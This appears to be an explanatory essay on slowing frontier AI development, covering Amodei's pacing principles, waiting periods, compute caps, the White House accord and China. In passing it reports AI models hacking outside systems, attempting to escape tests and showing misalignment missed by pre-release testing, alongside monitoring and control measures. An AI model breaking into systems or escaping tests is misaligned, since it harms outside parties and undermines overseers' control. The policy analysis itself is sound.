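Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Companies cannot easily take the second without government help, because an agreement between competitors to hold back may break antitrust law. According to Lawfare, a company that pauses alone raises little concern because there is no agreement, but the legal risk grows as companies make stronger commitments to each other. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause and notify the others, who would then pause work on similar models until the problem was under control. The version with the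 least legal risk lets each company decide for itself whether to pause, but it is also the easiest to ignore.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for American legislation:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models.
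3. **Embedded evaluators.** The voluntary commitment from September becomes compulsory.
4. **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Models that reach certain levels of capability may not go ahead unless safety and security have improved to match.

He would also let the government use a defined procedure to block a model's release, or its training and internal use. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their negligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises much of the essay but strongly agrees on state laws and liability.

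### How a waiting period slows the feedback loop

The speed limit is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. During each new model's waiting period, developers cannot use it to speed up capability research.

Suppose each new model requires as much research as people could do in twelve months without AI, and each doubles the speed of later research. Model A is already in use, so research now runs at 2× speed. Under a three-month wait, the company must keep using the older model for research for three months after it finishes each new one.

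| Model | Finished without a wait | Finished with a three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| B | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| C | Month 9 | Month 10.5 |
| D | Month 10.5 | Month 13.5 |
| E | Month 11.3 | Month 15 |

Without the wait, each gap between models is half as long as the one before, so every later model would arrive before month 12. With the wait, models can keep arriving after month 12, because the models doing the research are always at least three months old. The wait slows a company only a little if its models take a year to build, but a great deal if they take a month.

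During the wait, the company could still sell the new model, test it or use it for safety research. Its safety researchers would then have a better assistant than its capability researchers, the opposite of what critics of automated research fear.

A company could get around such a rule by releasing many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last, or by running the forbidden research on chips that nobody was checking. It could also hire more researchers and buy more chips without breaking the rule.

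### What the companies and the White House have done

Anthropic's voluntary measures are weaker than the laws Amodei proposes. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days, rather than 60 to 90, before using each new frontier model for capability research. It has also paused model launches, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

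Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay in which he gives the main reasons as better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

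Both companies had already tightened their supervision. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity and automatically pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Safety experts welcomed the changes, though some thought they did not go far enough.

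OpenAI's slowdowns were mostly involuntary. Parrack mentions failed training runs, pauses and a cancelled release, which together delayed the company by weeks to months. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

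That was also the day, 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord says that companies building frontier models should have four layers of control:

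- internal controls that monitor capabilities and alignment, and keep models from hacking in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. None of the four layers limits how fast anyone develops AI, but regular outside audits could make a later limit easier to enforce.

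### How much time the measures would gain

The AI Futures Project used its computer model of AI progress to estimate the delay from each measure. The figures for waiting periods and the pretraining delay come from Lifland. The last row, a limit on the share of computing power a company may spend on capability research, comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
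|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Research limited to 15% of computing power | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

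A waiting period delays the later milestone more because the company has to wait again with each new model on the way there.

The pretraining delay gains so little time because it stops only pretraining. Anthropic's researchers and their AI agents can go on designing experiments and improving algorithms, and the postponed model will benefit from what they find. The company loses six weeks of help from that model. If the model would have made research 6% faster, for example, having it 42 days late slows progress by about two and a half days. The delay would gain much more time if the postponed model were the first dangerous one, since that model would then arrive up to six weeks later.

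These are medians from wide ranges of outcomes. The estimate for the 60–90 day wait generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The 14-day estimate assumes that the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The model also did not predict the speed-up at Anthropic. The ranking of the measures is more trustworthy than the number of days.

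The figures also do not measure what people do with the time. Six weeks spent making the weights harder to steal could be worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrived only two days later.

### Caps on computing power or tests of safety

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. The most developed disagreement is over whether to cap the computing power companies use for research or hold back models until they pass a safety test.

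Larsen and Dean propose that companies first log everything that runs on their chips, classify it and publish the totals. An independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 64% to 19%. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for safety and other research that adds little capability from 4% to 11%. The categories are hard to define, and safety work that also improves capability would count towards the cap.

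A cap slows automated research more than human research. Suppose progress on algorithms depends equally on researchers and experiments, as in Cotra's calculation. Cutting the research share from 64% to 15% leaves experiments with less than a quarter of their previous computing power. Progress then slows by a factor of about two if humans do all the research, but by a factor of about four if AI does, because the AI researchers run on the same chips.

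But a fixed percentage allows more research as the company grows. If total computing power doubles every year, 15% of it will equal the original 64% in about two years. A waiting period, by contrast, does little at first and more as models arrive faster. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (LessWrong, 2026), elifland and romeo judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them.

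Amodei's fifth principle instead makes progress conditional on safety. Its advantage over a cap is that the delay ends when there is a reason to end it. A cap slows harmless and dangerous work alike, with no indication of when to lift it. Carlsmith's red and green lights follow the same logic as Amodei's principle.

A safety threshold requires somebody to judge whether a model is safe. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models, but thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested judgements. Events in 2026 support his view. Anthropic's tests before release missed the severity of the misalignment behind its models' break-ins, so a safety threshold based on those tests might well have let the models through. Until the tests improve, a cap on computing power is the more dependable way to slow down, because auditors can measure computing power without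 judging whether a model is aligned.

Even a waiting period depends on knowing how companies use their computing power. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any restriction by doing the prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. A check of how Anthropic divides its computing power would provide this information, but Anthropic dropped the one planned for METR's autumn assessment.

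### Whether a year or two is enough

Amodei writes that with the right choices the risks of AI can become "very small". Lifland replies that this would take many years. They disagree less about Amodei's more modest claim that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post reports that Amodei has put the chance of disaster at around 15–25%. If the risk starts at 20% and alignment research halves it every year, it falls to 5% after two years, but takes nearly eight years to reach 1 in 1,000, the level at which McAleese would call the problem solved. To get there in two years, research would have to remove about 93% of the remaining risk each year, which nobody has shown it can do.

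Larsen and Dean do not expect a year to be enough either. They would use the year gained from their cap to set up a more durable arrangement, such as Plan A or a halt.

### Whether China has to be included

A longer slowdown is harder to sustain without China. Amodei estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6–12 months. Lifland therefore thinks that a slowdown of many years needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as the US could without losing.

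Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He wants safety talks with China while limits on chip exports continue. The White House has already set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is far short of an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

Parrack argues that the US has enough of a lead over China to slow down, with about nine times as much AI computing power. One leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. Slowing down could also prevent damaging failures and give companies time to protect their models from spies, since the lead is worth little if China can steal the models overnight.

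By Parrack's ratios, if Chinese companies used 64% of their computing power for capability research, American companies under the 15% cap would together still have about twice as much for that research as China. But the leading American company would have nearly a fifth less than the leading Chinese one. Whether American companies could keep their lead under the cap would then depend on how widely they shared their results and whether China pooled its chips.

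The advantage in chips therefore lets the US slow down to about China's pace. If it went slower than that for long, it would lose its lead. Lifland and colleagues note that China would slow down too, because its companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. Nobody knows how much China would slow down, so nobody can predict how long the US could keep up a slowdown on its own.

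### Commercial motives and opposition to slowing down

The pretraining announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether it was safety-washing, since Anthropic might have recently finished pretraining other models and planned to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. An audited record of how Anthropic used its chips between November and January would be better evidence than either comment.

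Suspicion about motives began well before November. Quartz read the January essay partly as a "positioning statement", and Basu notes that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks" in a leaked prospectus that also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Amodei says openly that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without losing commercial advantage. A rule that slows everyone equally suits whoever is ahead, which is a reason to examine the details of Anthropic's proposed rules, but it doesn't make a slowdown less useful.

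Mowshowitz's more basic complaint is that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. Amodei hopes that by leading the industry, Anthropic can pull competitors towards better safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that a company can have some of this influence without leading.

One of StanislavKrym's commenters defends the strategy with a rough calculation. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic reaches advanced AI first and a 60% chance when a competitor does, then Anthropic stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But any company that thinks itself the most careful can make the same calculation, and then none of them stops. The calculation therefore supports rules that bind every company, which Amodei is also asking for.

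Others oppose slowing down at all. The Internet Governance Project (2026) dismissed Anthropic's June proposal as a "quasi-doomer revival" and worried about the growing ties between leading AI developers and American national security agencies. Two days before that proposal, an executive order created a voluntary programme that lets the government review powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Pacing would require much closer supervision than this programme does, so people who fear state control of AI have a reason to object even if they accept that the technology is dangerous.

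Bostrom's point that delay leads to deaths also applies to pacing. It is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Waiting periods and caps would at least leave existing models available to medical researchers, and a cap could free more computing power for them.
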